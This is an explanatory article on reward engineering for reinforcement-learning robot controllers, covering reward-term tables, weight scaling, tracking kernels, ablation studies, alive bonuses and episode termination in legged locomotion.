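# Multi-term reward engineering for robot locomotion and manipulation

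## How robots are trained with a sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, the program that moves the robot, by trial and error. The controller tries out movements, and a formula scores each moment with a single number called the reward. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the controller to make high-scoring movements more likely. Since about 2018, roboticists have used this method to make four-legged robots trot and climb stairs and, more recently, to make humanoids walk, dance and lift boxes.

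The reward formula is usually a sum of many parts. Some parts add points for doing the task, such as moving at a commanded speed. Others subtract points for high motor torque, a tilted body or jerky commands. The designer picks the parts and multiplies each by a number that sets its importance. This work is called reward engineering. In the survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe balancing the parts as laborious and find no general rules for defining them.

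### The training loop

Training produces a policy: a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to its next action. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one for ANYmal, a dog-sized robot with four legs and twelve motorised joints. According to Ha and colleagues, most later work on legged robots builds on their code. Their loop runs fifty times per simulated second:

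1. The policy reads the robot's state: body velocity, the direction of gravity, joint angles and speeds, its own previous output, the commanded velocity, and 108 measurements of the terrain around the body.
2. It outputs twelve numbers, a target angle for each joint.
3. A low-level controller converts the targets into torques. The usual choice is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which computes τ = k_p(a − θ) − k_d·θ̇, where a is the target angle, θ the measured angle and θ̇ the joint's speed. It acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, plus a damper.
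4. The simulator advances the physics, here by four steps of 0.005 seconds.
5. The reward formula turns the result into one number.

The joint generally does not reach its target, and it doesn't need to. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) set the spring constant k_p on ANYmal to 50 newton-metres per radian. A target 0.2 radians from the joint's present angle then produces about 10 newton-metres of torque before damping, so the policy can push against the ground by setting a target that the leg cannot reach. Policies commonly run at 50 Hz, but the exact rate is not critical; Hwangbo and colleagues ran their walking policies on the robot at 200 Hz.

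The loop repeats until the episode ends. In Rudin and colleagues' set-up, an episode ends when the robot's body hits the ground or 20 seconds have passed. The simulator then puts the robot back at a starting position.

### Return, discounting and PPO

The quantity that training maximises is the return, the sum of all rewards in an episode with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

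The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, also shapes the robot's behaviour, though tables of reward terms don't list it. It can be expressed as a half-life, the time after which a reward counts half as much. Rudin and colleagues used γ = 0.99, which at 50 steps a second gives a half-life of about 1.4 seconds. Hwangbo and colleagues used 0.9988 for walking, which gives a half-life of 5.77 seconds. When they tried a half-life of about 2 seconds, the policies performed almost as well but stood less naturally. Their explanation is that over a long horizon, the steady penalty for holding a bad stance outweighs the brief penalty for moving out of it.

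Most of the work in this field maximises the return with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). The policy outputs a probability distribution over actions, so the robot tries slightly different actions in similar situations. PPO runs the policy for a short stretch and records the rewards. A second network, the critic, estimates the return from each state. The difference between the return that followed an action and the critic's estimate is that action's advantage. PPO then raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the others. To keep one batch of data from ruining the policy, PPO removes any incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio, typically 20 per cent, before it collects fresh data. In the paper's tests on seven simulated control tasks, scored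 so that 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without any limit.

*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) calls PPO the de facto standard but uses algorithms that reuse old data, and these learned humanoid walking faster than PPO in the paper's tests. All these methods take the reward as one number per step.

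### Thousands of simulated robots

PPO discards its data after each update, so it needs a lot of it. Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 copies of ANYmal at once on a single graphics processor. Each copy took 24 steps between updates, which gives 98,304 samples per update, and after 1,500 updates the policy could climb stairs. The full run covered about 147 million control steps, or 34 days of robot time, in less than 20 minutes. The speed came from Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator that keeps both the physics and the neural network on the graphics processor. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) reports training 100 to 1,000 times faster than with a simulator on an ordinary processor. At this speed, a designer can change a reward weight, retrain, and watch the new gait within the hour.

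No simulator matches the real machine, so the usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training so that the policy tolerates errors in them. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, did this for Minitaur, a small quadruped with eight motors. At the start of each episode they drew new values for body mass (80 to 120 per cent of the measured value), friction coefficient (0.5 to 1.25), control delay (0 to 40 milliseconds) and several other quantities. Rudin and colleagues also pushed the robot every ten seconds. In the tests of Tan and colleagues, the returns of the randomised policies varied less between simulated environments but were lower on average, and the team advises using randomisation only when necessary.

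If the policy then runs on the physical robot without further training, the transfer is called zero-shot. Rudin and colleagues achieved this, but they capped the commanded velocity at 0.6 metres per second on the hardware because errors in the robot's terrain map made the policy less reliable at higher speeds.

### Why the reward has many terms

The reward at each step has the form

r = Σ wᵢrᵢ

Each reward term rᵢ is one measurable quantity, such as squared torque, and each weight wᵢ is the number that multiplies it. Task terms pay for the job itself. Regularisation penalties are negative terms that discourage costly or rough motion. The reward of Rudin and colleagues has nine terms: two pay for following the commanded velocity and turning rate, one encourages longer steps, and the remaining six are penalties. (Some researchers multiply terms together instead of adding them, but the sum is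 far more common.)

A reward for forward speed alone leaves much of a robot's behavior unspecified, though it would be simpler than a sum of terms. A crouched shuffle, a gallop and a gait that drags one leg all earn the same reward at the same speed, because the formula has no terms for posture, effort or how the feet meet the floor. Ha and colleagues note that rewarding a simulated humanoid for forward motion often makes its joints oscillate at high frequency, a motion that should not be run on real motors.

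A reward for success alone fails earlier in training. Suppose a robot earns 1 for crossing a line ten metres away and 0 otherwise. An untrained policy sets near-random joint targets and falls over almost at once, so every episode returns 0. Every advantage is then close to 0, and PPO has no useful signal for improving the policy. A dense reward avoids this problem by giving graded feedback at every step, so a policy that staggers half a metre forward scores better than one that falls where it stands.

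A reward with few terms can work in a narrow setting. Tan and colleagues used only two terms for Minitaur, distance covered minus a weighted amount of energy, and never tuned the weight because a wide range of values worked. Where other projects add penalties, they restricted the legs to poses that avoid self-collision and ended the episode when the body tilted more than 0.5 radians. To get a trot, they supplied the rhythm as a pair of sine waves, since they saw no clear way to produce that gait through the reward.

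The basic difficulty is that the designer wants a behaviour but the optimiser receives a single number. A policy can make up for a loss in one term with a gain in another, at a rate set by the weights. In the reward used by Rudin and colleagues, perfect tracking of the commanded velocity adds 1 and each unit of squared torque subtracts 0.00002 (both are multiplied by the same time step, which cancels). An extra 1,000 units of squared torque therefore subtract 0.02. Any change of gait that adds this much squared torque but improves the velocity score by more than 2 per cent of its maximum increases the sum of the two terms, even if the designer did not want that change. The designer sets this rate only indirectly, by choosing weights for two quantities in different units, and with nine terms there are 36 such pairs.

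Only the ratios between the weights matter, because multiplying every weight by ten leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Hwangbo and colleagues relied on this when they fixed the penalty for a fall at 1 and tuned the other weights around it. They report that the robot moves unnaturally when the penalties on torque and joint speed are low, and stands still when they are high, because standing incurs little penalty and the first clumsy attempts at a step all score worse. Finding weights in between took about two days for walking. A policy for getting up after a fall took about a week, largely because safety concerns such as hard impacts and fast-swinging legs are not intuitive to express as penalties.

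Training this way leads to two kinds of failure. Reward hacking is gaining high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. The optimiser works correctly in such cases, and the fault lies in the reward formula or the simulation. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on the physical robot. On the physical robot, motors heat up, signals arrive after varying delays, and rubber feet deform, whereas most simulators assume rigid feet. Tan and colleagues measured the gap by using the same reward formula to compute the return in simulation and on the robot, then subtracting one from the other.

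Unwanted behavior and failure to transfer to hardware can occur separately. A policy with an ugly gait may transfer perfectly, and a policy that does exactly what the designer wanted in simulation may fall over on the robot because of an unmodelled delay. The two problems occur together when a policy earns a high reward by exploiting an error in the simulated physics, because that error is absent on the real robot.

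### From simulated walkers to hardware

Reinforcement learning for walking is older than deep neural networks. Ha and colleagues trace it back more than two decades, to researchers who wrote a gait controller by hand and let the algorithm adjust a few parameters on the robot. Progress was slow. The US defence research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called Learning Locomotion that ended in 2009. Four of its six teams completed the challenge, but learning made up only a small part of their software.

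Deep networks changed this first in simulation. By 2017, Schulman and colleagues had trained a simulated humanoid to run towards moving targets and get up off the ground while being pelted with cubes. It was not yet clear whether such policies would work on real robots. When Tan and colleagues trained Minitaur in an off-the-shelf simulator, the real robot fell immediately. After they added an accurate motor model and realistic delays, it galloped at 1.18 metres per second, against 1.34 in simulation, and used 35 per cent less power than an expert's hand-tuned gallop of similar speed.

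In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) avoided the gap between simulation and the real world by training on a physical Minitaur robot. They needed an algorithm that learns from few trials, because many trials can damage a legged robot. Most groups still train in simulation.

Hwangbo and colleagues applied the method to the larger ANYmal robot in 2019. Its motors drive the joints through springs and are very hard to model, so they recorded under four minutes of motor data and trained a network to predict the torque. Policies trained without that network could not take a single step on the robot. With it, ANYmal reached 1.5 metres per second, 25 per cent above its previous record. Training took four hours for walking and eleven for getting up after a fall. The fair comparison for Rudin and colleagues' twenty minutes is the 82 to 120 hours they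 list for earlier policies that also sense the terrain.

### Reward tables in 2025 and 2026

Long rewards are still common despite faster training. Seo and colleagues write that rewards for humanoids often have more than twenty terms. This is a practitioners' estimate, not a count, but the tables in recent papers' appendices make it believable. *HORIZON* (2026) uses fourteen weighted terms for a walking robot. *CLOT* (2026), which uses a person's movements to steer a humanoid remotely, has at least sixteen, with weights from 0.0001 to 160. *ULC* (2025) and *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (2026) each have more than ten. Legged robots still need walking terms when they are trained for manipulation. The reward in *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) covers torso height and tilt to help the arms, but also penalises moments when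 both feet leave the ground.

The weights often change with the task or the robot. In *AnyBody* (2026), the main position term has a weight of 3 for locomotion and 12 for writing and reaching, while the smoothness penalties stay the same. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) has a separate table for each robot, and *Learning to Walk With Less* (Affonso, Tommaselli and colleagues, 2026) also uses different weights for each robot. *SSR* (2026) weights each term and also each of three groups of terms (locomotion, footholds and style).

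Some researchers use shorter rewards. Seo and colleagues trained two humanoids to walk over rough terrain using a reward with fewer than ten terms, and argue that short rewards are easier to tune. The reward in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) has eight terms, five of which compare the robot with a reference motion. This is a recorded or designed movement for the policy to imitate, and it already fixes the posture, gait and timing that longer rewards have to specify term by term.

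## The terms of a walking robot's reward

Most rewards for walking at a commanded velocity derive from a table that Rudin and colleagues published in 2021, in the appendix to their study of twenty-minute training. It lists nine terms, each with a formula and a weight. *CARO* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) still uses that study's code. It trains the Lite3, a quadruped of about 11 kilograms, with fourteen reward terms. Nine are of the same kinds as those in the 2021 table, and the other five cover tilt, body height, joint limits, foot slip and standing still. *CARO* studies unexpected loads, and all the policies it compares use this reward.

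The table below compares the two. The last column is an illustration, not data from either paper. It shows how much reward a plausible motion of a twelve-joint robot would lose at the 2026 weight, assuming σ = 0.25 as in the 2021 table.

| Term | Formula | Rudin and colleagues, 2021 | Yang and colleagues, 2026 | Example and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | exp(−(velocity error)²/σ) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 m/s error: 0.30 |
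| Yaw-rate tracking | exp(−(turning-rate error)²/σ) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 rad/s error: 0.15 |
| Vertical velocity | (vertical speed)² | −4 | −2 | 0.1 m/s: 0.02 |
| Roll and pitch rate | (roll rate)² + (pitch rate)² | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.5 rad/s: 0.013 |
| Orientation | (sine of tilt angle)² | none | −0.2 | 10° tilt: 0.006 |
| Base height | (height − 0.36 m)² | none | −1 | 5 cm too low: 0.0025 |
| Torque | sum of squared joint torques | −2×10⁻⁵ | −1×10⁻⁵ | 15 N·m per joint: 0.027 |
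| Joint acceleration | sum of squared accelerations | −0.001 | −2.5×10⁻⁷ | 100 rad/s² per joint: 0.03 |
| Action rate | sum of squared changes in output | −0.25 | −0.01 | 0.2 per output: 0.005 |
| Collisions | number of unwanted contacts | −0.001 | −1 | one contact: 1 |
| Joint limits | sum of angles beyond the limit | none | −10 | one joint 0.02 rad over: 0.2 |
| Foot slip | sum of foot speeds during contact | none | −0.05 | one foot at 0.2 m/s: 0.01 |
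| Foot air time | sum of (time in air − 0.5 s) | 2 | 1 | one landing after 0.3 s: 0.2, once |
| Standstill | sum of joint distances from default pose | none | −0.05 | 0.4 rad in total: 0.02 |

The 2021 weight of 0.001 on squared joint acceleration is probably an error or refers to other units. In radians and seconds, it would give the example a penalty of 120, while the velocity-tracking reward is at most 1. The later weight is 4,000 times smaller.

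### Velocity and posture

Few researchers have removed these terms one at a time, so some of the behaviours described here are predicted from the formulas rather than observed in experiments.

Linear velocity tracking compares the robot's forward and sideways velocity with the command. Without it, almost every term left in the table is a penalty, and a robot can avoid nearly all of them by standing still. Yaw tracking compares the robot's turning rate with the command. The linear term measures velocity relative to the robot's own heading, so without the yaw term a robot could walk in circles at the commanded speed without losing any reward.

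The penalties on vertical velocity and on roll and pitch rate discourage motion that isn't part of the command. Without them, the body can bounce and rock freely as long as its horizontal speed is right.

A robot can also hold a bad posture, which penalties on speed don't prevent. The 2021 table has no term for tilt or height. Rudin and colleagues often got policies that held the body unreasonably high or low, and they had to tune the weights to fix this. Yang and colleagues penalise tilt and height directly.

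Whether a tilt penalty makes sense depends on the ground. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for training robots, has separate reward settings for ANYmal on flat and on rough ground. The flat-ground settings penalise tilt with a weight of 5, according to *Fingers as Legs* (Kazemipour, Zheng and Katzschmann, 2026), which adapts them to a robotic hand that walks on its fingertips. The rough-ground settings, which *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) lists in full, have no tilt penalty. This is probably because a robot on a slope has to pitch with it. Because the hand's palm rests at an angle, Kazemipour and colleagues measured tilt from the hand's normal stance rather than from the horizontal.

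### Joints and contacts

The torque penalty discourages effort, and the acceleration penalty discourages sudden changes in joint speed. Without them, the robot could move forcefully and jerkily without losing reward. The action-rate penalty similarly discourages sudden changes in the policy's output.

The joint-limit term adds up how far each joint has gone past a soft limit, which usually lies a little inside the mechanical stop. Without this term or another that involves the joint's angle, the joint can end up resting against the stop. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) left out the penalty on waist rotation while training a simulated humanoid for rough ground, and the waist sat at its 45-degree limit on every step. Yet this policy had a higher logged reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and a lower fall rate (2.8 per cent against 5.3). According to Bora, when no term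 fixes a joint's angle, any slight side effect of the other terms can push the joint in one direction until it reaches the end of its range. Bora eventually fixed the problem by giving the waist a commanded angle and rewarding the policy for following it.

Rudin and colleagues' collision penalty counts contacts by the knees and shanks, and by the feet against vertical surfaces. Without it, a robot may kneel, drag its shins or brace itself against stair edges. But some of these contacts are useful. In *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) penalize a shank contact by 1 and reward velocity tracking by up to 5. Their ANYmal still put a knee on a large rock to climb it.

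The foot slip term penalizes the horizontal speed of a foot while it touches the ground. Without it, the robot can skate, because a sliding foot can still carry weight and keep the body at the commanded speed. He and colleagues include it in a group of "style" terms, along with penalties for stomping, jumping gaits and tilted body parts, and say these terms are meant to make movement more natural.

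### Foot air time

Unlike the other terms in the table, foot air time counts only when a foot lands. Yang and colleagues then add the time the foot spent in the air minus half a second, so a 0.7-second swing adds 0.2 and a 0.3-second swing subtracts 0.2. Rudin and colleagues included the term to get longer steps, which they found more visually appealing. Without it, a quick shuffle and a long stride score the same if they match in speed and effort.

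Suppose each of four feet swings for 0.3 seconds and lands twice a second. The eight landings each second produce a total loss of 1.6, or 0.032 per control step at 50 Hz, which is about as much as the torque penalty in the table.

The air-time term can't rule out a dragged leg by itself. A foot that never leaves the ground never lands, so it scores 0, which is better than the score for quick steps. Rudin and colleagues saw dragged legs, among other faults, before they tuned the weights. The same reward did not produce a walk on Cassie, a biped, until they added a reward for standing on one foot.

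Designers give air time very different weights. The weight is 2 in the 2021 table and 1 in the 2026 table. In Isaac Lab it is 0.5 for ANYmal on flat ground, 0.125 for ANYmal on rough ground and 0.01 for three smaller quadrupeds. A paper by He and colleagues leaves the term out, and its quadruped and humanoid still cross stepping stones and beams.

### Why a weight says little about importance

In the 2026 column, body height has 100,000 times the weight of torque (1 against 0.00001), but torque has the larger penalty in the example column. A body 5 centimetres too low adds a penalty of 0.0025, while torques of 15 newton-metres add 12 × 15² × 0.00001 = 0.027, more than ten times as much. This is because the weights multiply squared values, and 5 centimetres squared is only 0.0025 when measured in metres, while 15 newton-metres squared is 225. Joint acceleration has the smallest weight in the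 table, but its penalty is 12 × 100² × 2.5×10⁻⁷ = 0.03, slightly more than torque's.

Multiplying each weight by the typical size of its term gives a better estimate of the term's influence, but even that can mislead. Part of the torque only holds the robot up. Every gait that keeps the robot standing incurs the penalty for that part, so it has little effect on which gait the optimiser chooses. A term's influence depends on how much it differs between the available gaits.

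Typical sizes also change with the robot. Sabatini and colleagues list torque weights of 1×10⁻⁵ for ANYmal and 2×10⁻⁴ for the A1, a quadruped with about a quarter of ANYmal's mass. The twentyfold increase is reasonable, because a quarter of the mass needs roughly a quarter of the torque, and the squared torque is then about a sixteenth as large. Rudin and colleagues instead reduced the torque penalty when they moved from ANYmal to the A1, and they don't explain why. The Lite3 is also small, but its torque weight is the one Isaac Lab uses for ANYmal. If its joints averaged 5 newton-metres, the whole penalty would be 0.003, which would do little to discourage high torques.

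Rudin and colleagues multiply every reward weight by the length of a control step, 0.02 seconds, so that the sum over an episode approximates an integral over time. The totals for tracking and torque then stay about the same if the designer changes the control rate.

Two kinds of term don't follow this rule. The first kind rewards or penalizes events such as a landing, which happens once however many control steps there are. At 100 Hz instead of 50 Hz, the time step is half as long, so each landing counts half as much while the total for tracking stays the same. The second kind compares one step with the next. For the same smooth motion at 100 Hz, the policy's output changes half as much per step, and the squared change falls to a quarter. Yang and colleagues avoid this for joint acceleration by dividing the change in joint speed by the time step, but they leave their action-rate term undivided.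 Changing the control rate without adjusting the weights therefore changes the balance of the reward.

The kernel's width σ also acts like a hidden weight. With σ = 0.25, a speed error of 0.3 metres per second lowers the kernel's value by 0.30. With σ = 1, it lowers the value by 0.09, so every penalty counts for more than three times as much relative to that error. Sabatini and colleagues write the kernel with σ² and give σ as 0.5, which produces the same curve as in the 2021 table. If 0.5 is copied into the version without the square, the same error lowers the value by only 0.16.

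### The shape of the tracking kernel

For a velocity error e, the slope of the kernel is

−(2e/σ) · exp(−e²/σ)

The first factor grows with the error and the second shrinks. With σ = 0.25, the slope is steepest at an error of about 0.35 metres per second, where reducing the error by 0.1 raises the reward by about 0.17. The slope is shallower at smaller and larger errors, which causes a different problem in each case.

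The tracking reward is nearly flat when the robot's velocity is far from the target. If the command is 2 metres per second and the robot is standing still, its tracking reward is exp(−16), about one ten-millionth. Moving at 0.5 metres per second raises the reward to only about 0.0001. The penalty for the extra torque is likely to be far larger than that, so the policy gets a higher total reward by standing still.

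One remedy is to start with slow commands and raise them during training, as Bora did up to 2 metres per second. Another is to widen the kernel, as He and colleagues do with σ = 1, while raising the tracking weights to 5 for velocity and 3 for turning. At an error of 1.5 metres per second, their velocity term is about a thousand times steeper than the 2021 version. Close to the target the two are similar, because an error e reduces the reward by roughly (weight/σ) × e², and weight/σ is 5 for He and colleagues and 4 for the 2021 version. Their velocity term therefore responds to larger errors without losing precision near the target, but tracking then outweighs most of the penalties whenever the error is large.

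The width also has to suit the robot's speed. Kazemipour and colleagues command their hand to walk at up to 0.16 metres per second, and they use a width of 0.10 metres per second. At that top speed command, a hand that stayed still would earn 0.90 with the usual kernel, but only 0.08 with theirs if the formula squares the width, as in Isaac Lab.

The kernel is flat at the target, so halving an error of 0.1 metres per second gains only 0.03, and removing the last few centimetres per second of error gains almost nothing. In the table's example, drifting at 0.08 metres per second lowers the reward slightly less than the torque penalty does. The policy can therefore accept small errors in exchange for improvements in other terms.

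Bora turned this into a short proposition about standing still. Suppose that the command is zero and the robot drifts at speed v. Let g(v) stand for everything else about drifting that affects the return. For example, stepping slightly forward may be easier to balance than standing. The policy then maximises

f(v) = exp(−v²/σ) + g(v)

The kernel's slope is zero at v = 0, so the slope of f there is g′(0). If g′(0) is positive, however small, some drift scores better than none. Adding an L1 penalty, −λv, which is proportional to speed rather than its square, changes the slope at zero to g′(0) − λ. Standing still is then a local maximum whenever λ is larger than g′(0). A quadratic penalty would not achieve this, because its slope at zero is also zero.

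The same argument gives the size of the drift. Near v = 0 the kernel falls by about v²/σ, so the best drift speed is about g′(0) × σ/2. With σ = 0.25, an incentive of g′(0) = 0.4 per metre per second moves the optimum to about 0.05 metres per second.

Bora saw this behaviour in training. The kernel still returned 0.85 at a drift of 0.2 metres per second, and the humanoid crept forward on every zero command. Bora then added an L1 penalty on body velocity, with a weight of 1.5 and active only on zero commands, and measured a drift of 0.01 to 0.04 metres per second. The proposition follows from simple calculus and applies to any kernel of this shape. The experiment is weaker support because it comes from a single-author preprint and used one simulated robot and one training seed. Bora also gives no drift speed for the earlier policy, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

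Other designers have added terms for standing without this analysis. The standstill term of Yang et al. is also an L1 cost, but on joint angles rather than velocity. He et al. penalised joint motion during standing in a second stage of training so that standing would transfer better to their robots. The flat top also occurs at every other command. A robot told to walk at 1 metre per second may settle slightly below that speed to save torque, and Bora's fix does not cover this case.

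A piecewise-linear reward avoids part of the problem. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) trained a quadruped directly on hardware with a tracking reward that rises at a constant rate, from 0 when the robot moves backwards at the target speed to 0.5 at rest and 1 at the target. The reward then stays at 1 up to twice the target speed, so it doesn't discourage going too fast within that range. The formula divides by the target speed, so it can't handle a command to stand still. Bohlinger and colleagues also replace any negative total with 0, which creates another flat region where the penalties exceed the tracking reward and moving even worse doesn't lower the total.

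### Removing terms one at a time

The direct way to find out what a reward term does is to train without it. In *Acrobotics*, Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025) did this for a simulated ANYmal on a parkour course. Four runs with the full reward gave them a range for comparison. A new run with that reward should complete the course at least 87 per cent of the time, and its squared torque, summed over the joints, should be between 14,526 and 15,990.

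The torque and action-rate penalties were essential. Without the torque penalty, completion fell to about 1 per cent and squared torque doubled to 31,588. Without the action-rate penalty, completion was 0.2 per cent. Removing the collision penalty lowered completion to 45 per cent, and removing the foot air time term lowered it to 60 per cent. Rudin and colleagues had included air time for the look of the gait, so the size of this drop on obstacles is striking.

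Removing either of two other terms made no clear difference to completion. The robot completed 92 per cent of its runs without the penalty on joint acceleration and 89 per cent without the penalty on changes in torque. Gagné-Labelle and colleagues attribute this to the terms' tiny coefficients. The coefficient for torque changes is a millionth of the one for action rate, and the coefficient for acceleration is only 2.5 times the coefficient for torque changes.

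This may be right, but a small coefficient doesn't prove it, since squared accelerations are very large. Another possible explanation is that the action-rate and torque penalties already discourage much of the same motion. Removing one term at a time can't distinguish a useless term from a duplicated one. The acceleration penalty did have some effect, since squared torque rose to 16,677 without it. The paper claims that the other term also significantly affected squared torque, but the reported value, 14,996, is within the normal range.

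The experiment is better at finding large effects than small ones. It used four baseline runs, and training stopped at 5,000 iterations, a quarter of the full length. The comparison range is meant to contain nine out of ten new runs, so a result just outside it, such as the 83 per cent completion without the penalty for having all four feet in the air, may be due to chance. Gagné-Labelle and colleagues also caution that some terms exist to make the gait look natural, and that squared torque is only a rough measure of how natural it looks.

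Kazemipour and colleagues ran a more careful test on their walking hand, with twelve training seeds for each version of the reward and 256 simulated episodes for each trained policy. They added three terms to a fairly standard set of reward terms. A footprint term pulls each fingertip towards its place in the normal stance, a lift term encourages a stepping rate that rises with speed, and a direction term penalises fingertips that swing the wrong way.

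Only the footprint term clearly helped. Without it, the hand was 0.79 centimetres per second slower (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 1.19) and used all five fingers less often. As a side effect, the term tilted the fingertips about 9 degrees further towards their nails. The team could not establish a separate speed benefit for the lift or direction term by removing either or both. Removing the direction term increased the share of episodes that used all five fingers by 0.31.

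They also compared their reward with ANYmal's, after searching 24 random weight settings to adapt it to the hand. Policies trained with their own reward were 0.65 centimetres per second faster on average, and faster in ten of the twelve seeds. The comparison slightly favours the ANYmal reward, because the team had used six of the twelve seeds in choosing its weights and did not retune their own. The best setting in the search dropped the penalties for foot slip and unwanted contacts, but the search selected for speed, and the resulting policies planted fingers on their nails more often in every seed.

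All of these comparisons were in simulation, and only policies trained with the full reward ran on the physical hand. That reward still includes the direction term because those policies had already been trained with it.

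## Alive bonuses, falls and the end of an episode

Most training set-ups end an episode when the robot falls. Tables of reward terms don't list this rule, but it acts like a reward. After the fall, the policy receives no more rewards, which lowers the return if the remaining rewards would have been positive and raises it if negative. Many designers therefore add an alive bonus, a constant reward for each step in which the robot has not fallen.

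### What a fall costs

With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward c earned for n steps adds up to

c × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) / 0.01

Suppose a robot early in training earns −0.5 per step because its penalties exceed its task reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is −50 if it stays up forever, but about −4.8 if it falls and ends the episode after ten steps, so training teaches it to fall. An alive bonus of 1 per step raises its reward to +0.5 per step. Staying up forever then returns +50, while falling after ten steps returns only about +4.8.

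The table below adds other behaviours and a larger bonus. All its figures are illustrations.

| Behaviour | Reward per step before bonus | Return, no bonus | Return, bonus 1 | Return, bonus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staggers, falls after 10 steps | −0.5 | −4.8 | 4.8 | 43 |
| Staggers forever | −0.5 | −50 | 50 | 450 |
| Stands still forever | −0.1 | −10 | 90 | 490 |
| Walks, falls after 50 steps | 1 | 39 | 79 | 237 |
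| Walks forever | 1 | 100 | 200 | 600 |

Walking forever has the highest return in every column, because the bonus adds the same amount to every behaviour that never ends in a fall. But a policy that is learning to walk will fall many times. Without a bonus, a walk that ends after 50 steps has a higher return than standing still. With a bonus of 1 its return is slightly lower than that of standing still, and with a bonus of 5 it is much lower. To earn more than standing still, the walk has to last 60 steps (1.2 seconds at 50 Hz) with a bonus of 1, and 169 steps (3.4 seconds) with a bonus of 5. A policy that can't yet stay up that long may learn to stand still instead.

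A penalty for falling can replace the bonus. At this discount factor, a bonus b that continues forever is worth b/0.01, and a fall forfeits whatever part of it is still to come. A bonus of 1 therefore ranks policies in the same order as a single penalty of 100 at the moment of the fall. A penalty much larger than the loss per step can still be too small. With a loss of 0.5 a step and a penalty of 10, the beginner that falls after ten steps gets about −14, against −50 for staying up. The penalty has to exceed about 50 before staying up gives the higher return.

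### Why designers end episodes anyway

A robot lying on the floor needs little torque, so a reward with a large effort penalty can favour lying down. Ending the episode when the robot falls removes that option and makes the good steps before the fall easier to recognise. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in machine learning, describes a robot that walks perfectly for ten seconds, then falls and thrashes on the ground. If the episode continued, the penalties for thrashing would lower the estimated value of the walking.

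*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) studied the effect of termination on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright. The cost at each step was the squared angle from upright plus the squared torque. The controller multiplied the angle by a single adjustable number, θ, to get the torque, so the average cost could be plotted against θ. The best value was about −0.1. The curve had a second dip near θ = 0, where the motor does almost nothing and the pendulum hangs down. This dip is a local optimum, where any small change to θ raises the cost, so an optimiser that starts nearby can get stuck.

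They then ended the episode whenever the pendulum tilted more than 2 radians. With costs alone, this created a new dip at θ = 0.5, where the motor pushes the pendulum over, ending the episode before more costs accumulate. With an alive bonus, or with rewards that are never negative, termination removed the false optima instead.

The same team tested a simulated humanoid, ending the episode when any part except the feet touched the ground. This also removed local optima. They report only this helpful effect for the humanoid, so their evidence for a harmful effect comes from the pendulum.

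They suggest rewards that are never negative as a good default, because the designer then has no bonus or fall penalty to tune. They made theirs by putting each squared cost into an exponential, as the tracking kernel does. Optimisation on the pendulum was slower with these rewards. A walking reward that combines tracking kernels with penalties can still become negative.

Termination also limits what the policy experiences. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) use termination to enforce constraints in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, but warn that it confines training to a small set of states. A robot whose episodes end at every fall gets no practice at standing up, and Hwangbo and colleagues trained a separate policy for that.

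### Bonuses in the Gym benchmarks

Much of the research on alive bonuses uses OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated test tasks that the Farama Foundation now maintains as Gymnasium. Its tasks include Hopper, a single hopping leg; Walker2d, a pair of legs confined to a vertical plane; and Humanoid, which has a torso, arms and legs. All three reward forward speed, add an alive bonus, penalize large actions, and end the episode when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps.

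Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page gives the current settings for that task. At each step, the humanoid earns 5 for staying up, plus 1.25 times its forward speed in metres per second. The reward subtracts 0.1 times the sum of the squared actions and a small penalty for contact forces. The episode ends when the torso drops below 1 metre or rises above 2 metres. Each of the 17 actions lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so the action penalty is at most about 0.27. A humanoid that stands still earns nearly 5 a step, and it would have to run at 4 metres per second for the speed reward to match the bonus.

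Scores on this task are therefore hard to interpret. Standing for a full episode earns about 5,000. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, measured how long training took to reach an average score of 6,000, though they had doubts about this threshold. At the current weights, a humanoid that stays up for the full episode scores 6,000 by moving at a little over 0.8 metres per second.

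Mania and colleagues subtracted the alive bonus from the reward during training because it discourages exploration of policies that fall early. Their algorithm changes all of a policy's parameters at random, runs whole episodes, and moves the policy towards the changes that scored better. The policies had no neural network, yet they averaged over 11,500 on Humanoid, the highest score in the literature at the time.

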